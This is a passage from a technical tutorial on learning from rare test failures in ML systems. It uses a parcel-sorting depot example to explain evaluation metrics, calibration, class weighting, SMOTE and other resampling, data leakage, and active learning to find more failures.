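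The factor of 500 relies on the assumption that passes contribute nothing to the gradient, so it does not carry over directly to a failure predictor. A predictor needs passes in its training data, because if it were trained only on failures it would learn to flag everything. The assumption is more plausible for Liu and Feng's own example, training simulated traffic to provoke crashes. Discarding common events also creates no new failures, so a batch of 100 still contains 0.2 failures on average, and even the improved gradient estimate is very noisy.

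Deciding which events are informative is also difficult. An earlier version of the paper, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), warns that crashes alone may not be enough to train a safer car and that the training data should include near misses.

Larger batches reduce this noise without any new tests. The tester can also put some failures in every batch, as long as the calculation gives them correspondingly less weight. These methods usually work at ratios like the depot's 499 to 1. According to Liu and Feng, existing remedies generally work for ratios below 1,000 to 1, but the ratios in safety-critical perception for self-driving cars often exceed a million to 1. The ratio also rises as a system improves.

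### More tests at the same ratio

Suppose the tester runs another 5,000 random parcels and now has 20 failures and 9,980 passes. The ratio of passes to failures is still 499 to 1, but the predictor has much more to learn from. The chance that all 20 failures fall on the same side of an irrelevant number's median is about 1 in 500,000. Among 1,000 such numbers, the expected number for which this happens drops from two to 0.002. The bias given by King and Zeng's formula also halves.

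Wang (2020), in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*, proves a general version for logistic regression. As the data grow and events become rarer, the variance of the estimated weights becomes inversely proportional to the number of events, regardless of the total number of observations. Going from 10 failures to 20 reduces the standard errors by about 29%. If the 5,000 new parcels had all passed, the ratio of passes to failures would have doubled to 999 to 1, and the weights would be about as uncertain as before.

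The tester can therefore discard most of the passes without losing much. Wang shows that nothing is lost in the limit if the remaining passes still far outnumber the failures. Duplicating failures adds no information and can make the estimates less precise. King and Zeng had 303,814 records of pairs of countries, of which 1,042 were at war, and argue that researchers could delete nearly 300,000 of the peaceful ones with little effect on their conclusions. When collecting passes takes a lot of time or money, King and Zeng seldom recommend more than two to five passes for each failure.

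These findings assume a fair number of events and a suitable model, so they are less reassuring with only ten failures. Keeping only as many passes as failures would leave the depot with 20 results. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) examined how this kind of cut affects models made of many decision trees. According to the paper, the predicted probabilities got worse at a ratio of 70 to 1 mainly because so few examples were left.

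Doubling the data does not help with the other problems. The best cut-off is still 2%, the failed catalogues are still missing, and a batch of 100 still has an 82% chance of containing no failure.

### How to score a predictor

Accuracy is nearly useless for rare failures, so testers use measures that treat failures and passes separately. *Recall* is the share of real failures that the predictor flags. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of passes that it flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged inputs that really fail. Consider a predictor with 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate, applied to 100,000 parcels:

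| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Passes | 4,990 | 94,810 | 99,800 |

Only 180 of the 5,170 flagged parcels are failures, a precision of 3.5%. With *r* for recall, *f* for the false-alarm rate and *p* for the failure rate,

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

This predictor is right 95% of the time, less often than one that passes every parcel. Its alarms would be a poor reason to stop the belt, because there are 28 false alarms for each correct one. But they would be useful for choosing tests, since flagged parcels fail about 17 times as often as random ones. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.18% for half of the alarms to be correct at the same recall.

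Precision depends on how common failures are in the evaluation set. If half the parcels in that set were failures, the same predictor would have a precision of 95%. That figure would be correct for the evaluation set but a poor guide to the predictor's precision at the depot.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It is low if either is low, and here it is 6.7%. It also changes with the failure rate, so a tester cannot compare it with the scores in Hosseininasab and Shugan's experiment, where the two classes in the test data were about equally common. F1 also weights precision and recall equally, but a depot would rarely value them equally.

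All these figures describe one cut-off. A *precision-recall curve* plots precision against recall as the cut-off moves, so the tester can see how many more false alarms come with catching each extra failure. The more familiar ROC curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate. The area under it is the probability that a random failure receives a higher score than a random pass, so it does not depend on how rare failures are. This area is a fair measure of ranking, but it can be high even when most alarms are false.

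*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) reports the areas under the ROC and precision-recall curves for ten medical data sets. In one, 4% of people had undiagnosed diabetes, and the model for it scored 0.83 on ROC and 0.13 on precision-recall. In another, 1.8% of measurements in intensive care showed low blood sugar, and the model scored 0.88 and 0.22. Random guessing scores 0.5 on ROC but only the event rate on precision-recall, so the diabetes model's precision-recall area is about three times that of guessing, and the blood-sugar model's is about 12 times.

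Hosseininasab and Shugan found that all their methods performed about equally well by both kinds of area under the curve, and they conclude that such areas are uninformative when failures are missing from some regions. The result also casts some doubt on what their F1 scores measure. The methods may instead have ranked cases about equally well and differed mainly in how readily they flagged them as failures, in which case a better cut-off might have recovered much of the lost F1.

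A good ranking is enough for choosing tests, but setting a cut-off by cost also requires *calibration*, meaning that predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Of 1,000 parcels each given a 3% probability of failure, about 30 should fail. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues measure calibration with two figures. The intercept should be 0, and is negative if the predictions are too high overall. The slope should be 1, and is lower if the predictions are too extreme. The blood-sugar model ranked well but had a slope of 0.11.

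The Brier score, the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, is hard to interpret for rare failures. If 0.2% of depot parcels fail, giving every parcel a failure probability of 0.2% scores 0.001996, and giving every parcel a probability of zero scores 0.002. The scores are almost identical, even though a probability of zero means that failure is impossible.

### Enough failures to evaluate it

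A tester must evaluate the predictor on results it was not trained on, and these will include few failures. If the tester sets aside 1,000 of the 5,000 results at random, those 1,000 will contain two failures on average, with an 11% chance of containing none. With two failures, the measured recall can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

Splitting the ten failures evenly leaves five for training and five for evaluation. If the predictor catches all five, the tester can claim with 95% confidence only that its recall is above 55%. Cross-validation makes better use of the data by training several predictors, each without some of the results, and scoring each on the results it did not see. All ten failures then count towards the evaluation, but if the predictors catch nine of them, the 95% interval for recall still runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. Narrowing this to about 6 percentage points either way,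 at 90% recall, takes around 100 failures, or 50,000 random tests.

The false-alarm rate is much easier to measure, because passes are plentiful. With 4,990 passes, a measured rate of 5% has a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points. The tester can estimate recall from failures, the false-alarm rate from passes and the failure rate from the reference sample, then combine them in the precision formula. The tester can then add failures from targeted tests to the recall estimate, but that estimate applies only to failures like the ones used. If the targeted tests never included a catalogue, even a recall of 100% would not show whether the predictor can recognise a catalogue that will fail.

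Calibration is hardest to check for the parcels that look safest. If the predictor gives each of 4,000 parcels a 0.1% chance of failure, four should fail on average, but anything from one to eight failures would be unremarkable. The true failure rate could be half or nearly twice the prediction, and the evaluation would probably not show it.

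## Reweighting and resampling test results already collected

A tester with 4,990 passes and 10 failures can rebalance them before training a failure predictor, so that the failures count for as much as the passes, without running new tests. Rebalancing is very common. Intharah and colleagues found 34,416 works that cite SMOTE, the best-known method for creating artificial examples of a rare outcome. But rebalancing mostly makes the predictor more likely to predict failure, and a tester can get much the same effect by lowering the cut-off for predicting one.

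### Class weights and copied failures

Training searches for the parameters that give the lowest total loss on the training data. For a predictor of probabilities, the loss on one test is usually −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability that the predictor gave to the outcome that occurred. *Class weights* multiply the loss on every failure by a number *w*:

weighted loss = (sum of losses on passes) + *w* × (sum of losses on failures).

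With *w* = 499, the depot's 10 failures together count as much as its 4,990 passes. *Random oversampling* copies the failures instead of weighting them. If each failure appears 499 times in the training set, its loss is added 499 times in the ordinary sum, which then equals the weighted loss. The two methods therefore have the same best solution, as Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2025) also note in *Bias-Corrected Data Synthesis for Imbalanced Learning*.

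For the predictor that uses only the parcel's wrapping, the probability with the lowest weighted loss in a group with *a* failures and *b* passes is *wa* / (*wa* + *b*). Suppose the sample has 5 failures among 50 shiny parcels and 5 among 4,950 ordinary ones. Setting *w* to 499 raises the predicted probability of failure from 10% to 98% for shiny parcels and from 0.1% to 34% for ordinary ones. A 50% cut-off now flags only the shiny parcels, but any cut-off between 0.1% and 10% would do the same without the weighting.

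Class weights and copies have the same best solution, but training may produce different predictors. With class weights, most batches of 100 results still contain no failure, and when one does appear, its contribution to the gradient is 499 times as large as before. With copies, about half of each batch consists of failures, so training is steadier. But the copies double the size of the training set and still show only ten different parcels, which a flexible model can memorise.

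### Discarding passes

*Random undersampling* keeps all the failures and a random selection of the passes. If the tester keeps 1 pass in 499, the training set has 10 failures and 10 passes. Averaged over all possible selections, the loss is proportional to the weighted loss above, but any one selection of ten passes can be very unrepresentative. Fewer than 1% of the depot's passes have shiny wrap, so a selection of ten has a 91% chance of including none of them. The training set would then contain five shiny failures and no shiny passes, and the predictor would learn that every shiny parcel fails.

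Keeping a tenth of the passes is much safer. The predictor then trains on 509 results instead of 5,000 and will usually see a few shiny parcels that passed. Dropping passes is mainly worth doing when there are too many to store or process.

### SMOTE

SMOTE, short for Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique, creates new failures between existing ones. The method takes a recorded failure **x**ᵢ, finds its five nearest neighbours among the other failures, picks one of those neighbours, **x**ⱼ, at random, and places a new point somewhere on the straight line between the two:

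**x**_new = **x**ᵢ + *λ*(**x**ⱼ − **x**ᵢ), with *λ* drawn evenly between 0 and 1.

Suppose the depot's simulator produced one failure at a tilt of 40 degrees and a lamp brightness of 20%, and another at 60 degrees and 30%. If *λ* is 0.25, the new point has a tilt of 45 degrees and a brightness of 22.5%. SMOTE labels it a failure without testing it, although a tester with a simulator could check the label by running those settings.

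SMOTE may wrongly mark a new point as a failure. If the model fails on steeply tilted labels in dim light and also on straight labels in strong glare, a point halfway between has a moderate tilt and ordinary light, and will probably pass. With very few failures, this mixing is unavoidable. If five of the depot's failures involve shiny wrap and five don't, each failure has only four others of its own kind, so at least one of its five nearest neighbours must be of the other kind. With five failures or fewer, SMOTE can't run at its usual setting of five neighbours.

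One way to check the synthetic points is to hide some of the passes, run SMOTE on the remaining data, and count how many synthetic failures lie closest to a hidden pass. A. B. Hassanat and colleagues (2022) proposed this check and reported that synthetic failures often lie closest to a hidden pass. Intharah and colleagues rate the evidence as limited because it comes from one research group, and they found that only 6 of 71 studies of rebalancing examined the synthetic data directly.

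SMOTE also never generates a point outside the range of the recorded failures. If the weakest glare among the ten failures is 60 on some scale, no synthetic failure will have a glare below 60. SMOTE therefore does not close the gap King and Zeng describe between the weakest glare on record and the weakest glare that can cause a failure.

### Moving the cut-off

The tester can also leave the data alone and choose a better cut-off. Let *A* be the cost of flagging an input that would have passed, and *M* the cost of missing a failure. For an input with failure probability *p*, flagging costs (1 − *p*)*A* on average and not flagging costs *pM*. Flagging is cheaper when

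*p* > *A* / (*A* + *M*).

At the depot, a needless check costs 20 cents. A missed failure costs $10, but skipping the check saves 20 cents, so the net cost is $9.80. The cut-off is therefore 0.20 / (0.20 + 9.80), which is the 2% found earlier.

Class weights move the cut-off indirectly. A predictor trained with weight *w* gives a probability of 50% to an input whose real probability is 1 / (1 + *w*). With *w* = 49, that is 2%, so a weighted predictor with a 50% cut-off will flag the same parcels as an unweighted one with a 2% cut-off, provided both have learned the right probabilities.

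Full balancing uses *w* = 499, which puts the real cut-off at 0.2%. This cut-off is right only if a missed failure costs 499 times as much as a needless check. The depot would spend 20 cents checking a parcel with a 0.5% risk, even though the check saves only 5 cents on average. Balancing in effect sets the ratio of the two costs from the failure rate, which doesn't measure costs.

### From balanced probabilities to real ones

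Weighting failures by *w* multiplies the odds of failure by *w* in every group of inputs. To recover the real odds, the tester divides by *w*. If the balanced predictor gives a probability *q*, then

real probability = *q* / (*q* + *w*(1 − *q*)).

For the depot, with *w* = 499, a balanced probability of 50% corresponds to a real probability of 0.2%, 90% to about 1.8%, and 99% to about 17%. The 2% cut-off corresponds to a balanced probability of 91%. The same formula applies to copied failures, with *w* as the number of times each one appears, and to discarded passes, where *w* is 10 if the tester keeps one pass in ten.

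The formula assumes that the predictor has learned the balanced probabilities correctly. This can be checked against the clinical study by Andersen and colleagues, who trained models for their ten data sets, covering 605,842 patients, on the original data and on data balanced by copying, discarding or SMOTE. They then tested every model on patients in the original proportions. If balancing multiplies the odds by *w* and does nothing else, the calibration intercept should fall to −ln(*w*). The second column below gives this predicted intercept, calculated from the share of patients with the condition, and the others give the measured intercepts.

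| Condition and model | Predicted | Original data | Copies | Discarding | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| coronary artery disease, logistic regression | −2.08 | 0.05 | −2.08 | −2.12 | −2.05 |
| self-reported diabetes, neural network | −1.82 | −0.09 | −1.71 | −1.83 | −1.47 |
| undiagnosed diabetes, XGBoost (many small decision trees) | −3.18 | −0.20 | −3.27 | −3.42 | −1.81 |
| undiagnosed diabetes, AutoGluon (a mixture of models) | −3.18 | 0.20 | −1.36 | −3.51 | −2.04 |

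Discarding passing cases shifts the probabilities by roughly the predicted amount in all four rows, so the formula should undo most of the shift. Copying failures also produces roughly the predicted shift in the first three rows. In the fourth, the shift is much smaller, perhaps because the models memorised the copied patients instead of treating all similar patients as high-risk. SMOTE matches the prediction only for logistic regression. For XGBoost, it multiplied the odds by about 6, so the formula would make the probabilities about four times too low by dividing the odds by 24.

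*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* tested the formula directly on SMOTE, using gradient boosting, the same kind of model as XGBoost. It measured expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies when predictions are sorted into ten bands. The error was about the same with the formula (0.096) as without it (0.090). On one data set, about people's incomes, the formula more than doubled the error, from 0.035 to 0.082. The paper attributes this to SMOTE changing where the rare cases lie as well as how many there are. In the income data, many columns can only be 0 or 1, and SMOTE fills them with fractions that no real person has. The trees may have learned to recognise these artificial people, in which case their predictions for real people would have shifted very little and needed little correction.

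### How much damage, and whether it can be repaired

Uncorrected probabilities can be badly wrong even when the ranking is intact. For undiagnosed diabetes, XGBoost trained on copied cases gave odds about 26 times too high. Its area under the ROC curve stayed at 0.83, but its Brier score rose from 0.027 to 0.162. Across all ten data sets, Andersen and colleagues report that balancing raised the Brier score by 0.029 to 0.080, depending on the method.

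*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* found less damage, except from discarding. It compared the remedies on five public data sets with two kinds of tree-based model, repeating each comparison with ten random seeds:

| Training | Calibration error | Area under ROC curve |
|---|---|---|
| original data | 0.052 | 0.850 |
| class weights | 0.058 | 0.861 |
| copies | 0.064 | 0.863 |
| SMOTE | 0.061 | 0.867 |
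| discarding | 0.186 | 0.839 |
| SMOTE, then Platt scaling | 0.021 | 0.848 |

Four of the five data sets had fewer than four common cases for each rare one, so the averages are weak evidence about a ratio of 499 to 1. In the fifth, where the ratio was 70 to 1, discarding common cases raised the calibration error from 0.008 to 0.395. The paper attributes this to the small training set, because a model trained on another random sample of about 50 examples did just as badly. But that sample was balanced too, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of balance. A model that learned nothing from balanced data except the proportions would give every case a 50% probability of being rare, although only 1.4% of cases are, and its calibration error would be about 0.49. The change in proportions could therefore account for the whole increase.

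Platt scaling, in the last row, recalibrates a predictor. The tester holds back some results from training, then fits an S-shaped curve that converts the predictor's outputs into the frequencies observed in those results. This brought the error well below that of the original models. Some of the improvement probably has nothing to do with SMOTE, since gradient boosting was poorly calibrated to begin with, but the paper does not report a recalibrated model without SMOTE for comparison. Recalibration also eliminated SMOTE's gain in ranking, partly because it held back 30% of the training data. At the depot, 30% would include only three failures, far too few to fit a curve. Intharah and colleagues add that in simulations by Carriero and colleagues (2025), recalibration could not always correct the miscalibration.

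### Whether rebalancing improves the ranking

The strongest evidence for oversampling comes from Kovács (2019), as described by Intharah and colleagues. Kovács tested 85 oversampling methods on 104 data sets with four kinds of model, and on average SMOTE did better than no oversampling for every model and every measure. The average area under the ROC curve rose from 0.857 to 0.900 for a support vector machine and from 0.812 to 0.881 for a single decision tree. A lower cut-off cannot explain these gains, because moving the cut-off doesn't change the ROC curve. The decision tree may have improved because decision-tree software often prunes branches that cover only a few examples, and oversampling adds examples to those branches.

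Kovács did not test class weights, tuned cut-offs or the stronger models, built from hundreds of trees, that practitioners now use for tabular data. Intharah and colleagues cite later studies that included strong models. Elor and Averbuch-Elor (2022) concluded that balancing helps weak models but not strong ones. Sakho and colleagues (2026) compared ten strategies on 13 data sets and found that doing nothing was competitive on most of them.

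In November 2026, Intharah and colleagues published a benchmark with 110 data sets and six kinds of model. SMOTE could run on 106 of the data sets, giving 636 pairs of data set and model. Many of their comparisons use the G-mean, which is the square root of the product of recall and the share of passes that the predictor correctly does not flag. A predictor with 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate has a G-mean of 0.92, even if only 3.5% of its alarms are correct, as at the depot.

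SMOTE beat no resampling in 83.5% of the pairs when measured by G-mean, 61.8% by F1, 49.7% by area under the ROC curve, and only 34.3% by area under the precision-recall curve. It worsened the Brier score in 470 of the 636 pairs. SMOTE's advantage largely disappears when the measure doesn't depend on the cut-off. Balancing raises recall but also produces more false alarms, and G-mean can still improve because it doesn't measure what share of the alarms are false.

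If a shift in the cut-off explains the gain, a tester should be able to get it without SMOTE. For random forests and gradient boosting, a tuned cut-off beat SMOTE's G-mean by a median of about 0.04. This comparison somewhat favours the cut-off, because Intharah and colleagues chose it to maximise G-mean on the training data. Class weights did about as well as SMOTE on all four measures they report for these models. Newer variants of SMOTE did not help either. In a second experiment, nine simple variants differed from the original by at most 0.002 in either area under the curve.

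They also tried SMOTE with TabPFN-3.5, a network trained in advance on many artificial tables. It can predict outcomes in a new table without further training. TabPFN-3.5 ranked cases better than random forests or gradient boosting, but SMOTE lowered its area under the precision-recall curve by a median of 0.032.

These findings are hard to reconcile with Kovács's averages, since the benchmark also included single decision trees and support vector machines. Part of the difference may come from how the results were counted, because large gains on a few data sets can raise an average even if SMOTE loses half of the individual comparisons. The clinical study is consistent with the newer results. Andersen and colleagues found that balancing changed the area under the ROC curve by −0.002 for copies, −0.004 for discarding and −0.01 for SMOTE. The one clear gain came from discarding in the blood-sugar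 data, which had 3.7 million measurements, but the area under the precision-recall curve fell there.

Papers that propose new oversampling methods report more favourable results, but they are weaker evidence. In Intharah and colleagues' sample, the new method beat SMOTE in 79% of comparisons that had a winner. About half of the 71 studies chose their settings by looking at the test results, and only one compared its method with plain class weights.

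Nearly all of this evidence comes from small tables, and half of the data sets in the published papers have nine columns or fewer. The benchmark's results were similar on five data sets with at least 100 columns, where SMOTE was ahead in 24 of 30 pairs by G-mean and in 9 by area under the precision-recall curve. These results give some reason to expect little from SMOTE on the 1,000 numbers that a network extracts from each parcel photograph.

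### Correcting the synthetic failures

Lyu and colleagues accept that synthetic failures can mislead a predictor, and try to measure and subtract the error. They can't measure it on the failures, because there are too few real ones to compare with. Instead, they make synthetic *passes*, of which there are plenty of real examples. At the depot, the tester would take ten passes, use SMOTE to create thousands of synthetic passes from them, and compare the predictor's average loss on those with its average loss on the remaining 4,980 real passes. The difference estimates how much SMOTE distorts the loss. During training, the method adds it to the loss on the synthetic failures:

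corrected loss = loss on synthetic failures + (loss on real passes − loss on synthetic passes).

This works if SMOTE distorts passes and failures by about the same amount. Lyu and colleagues prove that the remaining error depends on the difference between the two distortions and on ordinary sampling error. The assumption of similar distortion looks doubtful for the depot, because ten random passes are scattered over everything the depot handles, while failures may be in a few tight groups. SMOTE would then interpolate over much longer distances between passes than between failures.

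They tested the method on 9,012 heart ultrasound images, 1,246 of which showed severe dysfunction. With ordinary SMOTE, the correction helped in only 7 of 20 random splits of the data, and the average difference was indistinguishable from zero. They then distorted the synthetic points by pulling them towards the centre of their class, and the correction helped in all 20 splits at each of the four distortion strengths tested. But they distorted both classes in the same way, as the method assumes. The experiment shows that the correction works when its assumption holds, and that ordinary SMOTE on these images left little to correct.

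More data may reduce the distortion only slowly. Lyu and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, it shrinks no faster than (*k*/*n*)^(1/*d*), where *k* is the number of neighbours, *n* the number of real failures and *d* the number of columns. Collecting ten times as many failures reduces this quantity by 44% with four columns, but by less than 1% with 512.

### Leakage

Rebalancing the results before setting aside the evaluation data makes the evaluation scores far too high. Suppose a tester copies each of the ten failures 499 times and then sets aside a random fifth of all the results. Copies of every failure will almost certainly end up in both the training set and the evaluation set. A predictor that has memorised the ten photographs will catch every failure in the evaluation set but may catch none at the depot. With SMOTE the problem is harder to see, because a synthetic failure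 in the evaluation set is a blend of two real ones that may both be in the training set.

Intharah and colleagues describe a review by Vandewiele and colleagues (2021), which found more than 20 studies of premature birth with nearly perfect scores. The scores fell sharply when the reviewers split the data before oversampling. Resampling before splitting is a mistake that is still common. Of 110 applications of resampling that Intharah and colleagues read in full, 46 had resampled before splitting, 41 had resampled only the training data, and the order was not stated for the other 23. After weighting by period, they estimate that 37% of applications make this mistake.

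In 46 of the 110 applications, the evaluation data themselves had new proportions. This exaggerates precision even if no copy crosses the split.

To avoid both problems, the tester splits the data first, then rebalances only the training part and leaves the evaluation part in its original proportions. In cross-validation, the tester repeats the rebalancing for each split. Near-duplicates, like copies, belong on the same side of the split. For example, if a failure search has produced 200 variations on one crumpled label, all 200 should be in the training part or all 200 in the evaluation part.

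### Class weights in large networks

Class weights can lose their effect when a model is flexible enough to fit every training example. Byrd and Lipton (2018) showed this in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* They trained networks to tell pictures of cats from pictures of dogs, with class weights ranging from 256 to 1 in favour of cats to 256 to 1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many pictures the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the weights had no clear relation to that number. The same thing happened when they trained BERT, a language model, to recognise sentences with the same meaning.

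The reason lies in the shape of the usual loss. For an example that the network already classifies correctly, the loss is roughly e^(−*m*), where *m* is the margin, a measure of how firmly the network favours the right answer. Multiplying by a class weight gives

*w* × e^(−*m*) = e^(−(*m* − ln *w*)).

A weight of 499 therefore has the same effect as lowering the margin by ln 499, or about 6.2. If the network can fit all the training data, it can keep reducing the loss by raising every margin. A difference of 6.2 matters a lot when margins are around 5, but very little when they are in the hundreds. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) develops the theory of how the effect of weighting fades.

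The effect of class weights can fade in much simpler models too. With 1,000 unrelated numbers per photograph, even logistic regression can usually separate ten failures from 4,990 passes perfectly, and the weights will stop mattering if training continues long enough.

Several changes to training keep the weights effective. One is to stop early, which *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) identifies as a setting where weights help. Another is L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters that keeps the margins from growing without limit. Byrd and Lipton found that it restores some of the weights' effect, but how much depends on the size of the penalty, which makes a particular weight hard to interpret. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) confirmed the benefit of the penalty, but found that a weighted loss made no difference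 to deep networks on an imbalanced image dataset.

Changing the loss also works. If the loss falls like 1/*m* instead of e^(−*m*), a weight of *w* is equivalent to dividing the margin by *w*, even as the margins grow. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) proves a result of this kind for linear models and supports it with experiments on neural networks.

Another option is to keep the features a large network has learned and retrain only its last layer, which has far fewer parameters. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies how to weight the examples during this retraining so that the predictor does as well as possible on whichever class it handles worse. According to the same paper, discarding common examples can still help a model that fits every training example, because it changes which points the model has to separate. At the depot, that would mean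 discarding most of the data on what normal parcels look like.

### Choosing a remedy

The tester should first decide how to use the predictor. For choosing the next tests, only the ranking matters, so the tester can train the strongest available model on all the results without rebalancing and run the inputs with the highest scores. For flagging parcels, the tester sets the cut-off from the two costs, or from the number of checks staff can do in a day. If other people will read the probabilities, the training data should keep the real proportions of passes and failures, unless the tester has discarded some passes and corrected for it.

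Class weights are worth trying when the available model is weak, such as a single decision tree, or when training keeps producing a model that predicts a pass for every test. They take one line of code and add no synthetic data. The tester should undo the weights' effect on the predicted probabilities and check the results against the random reference sample, since this correction can fail for flexible models. SMOTE is the last option to try, and it should be used only if it beats both class weights and a tuned cut-off on real failures held out of training, by a measure chosen in advance.

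The depot's tester cannot run that last comparison because the differences in the benchmarks are mostly a few hundredths or less, far too small to detect with ten failures. The sensible choice is the unbalanced predictor with a 2% cut-off, treated as provisional until new tests produce more failures.

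## Choosing new tests to see more of the rare outcome

Rebalancing changes how much the depot's ten failures count for in training, but an eleventh failure can only come from a new test.

A copied failure gives the predictor no new information, and an interpolated one is only a guess. In the SMOTE example, SMOTE would record another failure halfway between the two simulated ones, at a tilt of 50 degrees and 25% brightness, without a test. If the tester runs those settings and the parcel reaches the right chute, the two failures probably belong to separate regions. If the parcel goes to the wrong chute, the tester has a real eleventh failure.

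Information theory puts a number on this. A test that fails with probability *q* reveals, on average,

−*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*) bits

about its own outcome. For a random parcel, with *q* at 0.2%, this is 0.02 bits. For a shiny parcel it is 0.47 bits, and for a test with even odds it is 1 bit, as much as 48 random parcels. A copy gives 0 bits, and so does a new test that is certain to fail. How much a test teaches about *other* inputs is a separate matter, which depends on how similar they are.

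A good failure predictor would make failures much easier to collect. If 3.5% of flagged parcels fail, as in the earlier example, the tester could get 100 failures from about 2,900 flagged parcels instead of 50,000 random ones. But ten failures are too few to train such a predictor, so the tester has to start with a cruder one, run the tests it selects, retrain it on the results and repeat. Machine learning researchers call this active learning.

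### Guiding tests with a Gaussian process

Nguyen, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the Reliability of an Image Classifier under Image Distortion*, apply this approach to classifiers that receive distorted pictures. They vary six parameters: zoom, rotation, horizontal shift, vertical shift, brightness and simulated rain. Each test applies one combination of values to a whole set of 1,000 to 10,000 labelled pictures and measures the classifier's accuracy. The combination counts as reliable if the accuracy reaches a chosen minimum *h*. They aim to train a predictor that can tell whether a new combination is reliable without running the test.

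The rare outcome in this study is "reliable" rather than "failing", because rotations go up to 90 degrees and most combinations of distortions make the classifier too inaccurate. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, the classifier is 99% accurate on undistorted pictures, but about 95% of the combinations in the evaluation set lower its accuracy below the 85% minimum.

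The method starts with a few random combinations and fits a Gaussian process to the measured accuracies. A *Gaussian process* is a probability distribution over functions, under which the function's values at any set of inputs jointly follow a normal distribution. For each untested combination *c*, it gives a predicted accuracy *μ*(*c*) and a standard deviation *σ*(*c*), which measures how uncertain the prediction is. Suppose that before any tests the expected accuracy is *m* everywhere, with standard deviation *s*. After one test with accuracy *y*, the prediction for a combination whose accuracy has correlation *r* with the tested one is

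*μ* = *m* + *r*(*y* − *m*), with *σ* = *s*√(1 − *r*²).

If *m* is 50%, *s* is 20 percentage points and the test gives an accuracy of 90%, the predicted accuracy of a similar combination, with a correlation of 0.8, is 82%, give or take 12 points. For a very different combination, with a correlation of 0.1, it is 54%, give or take almost 20 points. With more tests, the calculation uses a matrix of the correlations between them all.

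The next test is the combination with the highest value of

*βσ*(*c*) + *μ*(*c*) − *h*.

This favours combinations that are probably reliable and combinations about which little is known, and *β* sets the balance between the two. With *β* = 1 and *h* = 85%, the similar combination scores 0.09 and the very different one −0.11, so the tester runs the similar one. With *β* = 14, the scores are 1.65 and 2.48, so the tester runs the very different one. In Nguyen and colleagues' formula, *β* is about 14 at the tenth test and 22 at the 600th, so their search puts a lot of weight on uncertainty. Subtracting *h* doesn't affect which combination scores highest, because *h* is the same for all of them. The search therefore looks for the highest accuracy, not for the boundary between reliable and unreliable combinations.

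When failure is the rare outcome, the sign of the prediction flips, and the tester maximises *βσ*(*c*) + *h* − *μ*(*c*) instead.

### What the guided tests achieved

Nguyen and colleagues ran 600 guided and 600 random tests on each of six image collections. On CIFAR-10, random sampling found 27 reliable combinations and guided sampling found 130. They then trained five kinds of predictor (a decision tree, a random forest, logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network) and evaluated them on a grid of 4,096 combinations, with four values for each parameter. The table gives F1 for the reliable combinations, averaged over the five predictors.

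| Image collection | Random tests, no treatment | Random tests, class weights | Random tests, SMOTE | Guided tests, SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.651 | 0.694 | 0.731 | 0.756 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.413 | 0.559 | 0.593 | 0.653 |
| MNIST | 0.366 | 0.548 | 0.616 | 0.636 |
| Fashion | 0.211 | 0.394 | 0.438 | 0.533 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.359 | 0.526 | 0.566 | 0.595 |
| ImageNette | 0.656 | 0.668 | 0.710 | 0.799 |

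Guided tests raised F1 by 0.02 to 0.09 over unguided tests when both used SMOTE. The gains on CIFAR-100, Fashion and ImageNette are fairly convincing. The gains on the other three datasets are 0.03 or less and could be due to chance, since each result averages only three repetitions, with standard deviations of up to 0.06.

The study leaves out guided tests without SMOTE and guided tests with class weights or copies, so it is unclear whether SMOTE still helps once there are 130 real examples. It also leaves out a comparison with a tuned cut-off, which might have produced much of the improvement from the first column to the third. Four more elaborate methods, each using a different kind of neural network to generate artificial rare cases, scored below no treatment in 17 of 24 comparisons.

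These results may also not carry over to rare failures. Here the tester already knows one place where the classifier is reliable, because pictures with no rotation, shift or rain are the originals, and guided sampling can spread outwards from there. A tester looking for rare failures in a good system has no such starting point. Nguyen and colleagues describe the flipped rule but report no experiment with it.

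### Planning how many failures to aim for

In *Learning Failure-Inducing Models for Testing Software-Defined Networks*, Ollando, Shin and Briand (2022) calculate how many examples of the rare outcome the next round of tests should contain. Their tool, FuzzSDN, tests network controllers, the central programs that control where a network's switches send data. These controllers are ordinary software, but the same way of choosing tests could work for a trained model.

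Switches report to the controller in coded messages. FuzzSDN intercepts a message, changes some of its fields, sends it on and checks whether the network breaks down. In the first round the changes are random. A learning program then looks for rules in the results, such as "if the version is above 5 and the length is at least 10, the network fails". Each rule has a confidence, which is the share of matching messages whose outcome it predicted correctly. If 88 messages match a rule that predicts failure and 7 of them cause no failure, the confidence is 81/88, or 92%.

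To balance the data, FuzzSDN calculates

rare outcomes to aim for = (*N* + *n*)/2 − *R*,

where *N* is the number of tests so far, *R* the number of rare outcomes among them and *n* the size of the next round. The target can't exceed *n*. Suppose the first 200 messages cause 10 failures, and the next round will also have 200. The target is (200 + 200)/2 − 10 = 190 failures, which leaves 10 messages for passes. If two rules predict failure, with confidences of 0.8 and 0.7, FuzzSDN divides the 190 in that proportion and applies the rules 101 and 89 times. The remaining 10 messages follow the rule that predicts a pass.

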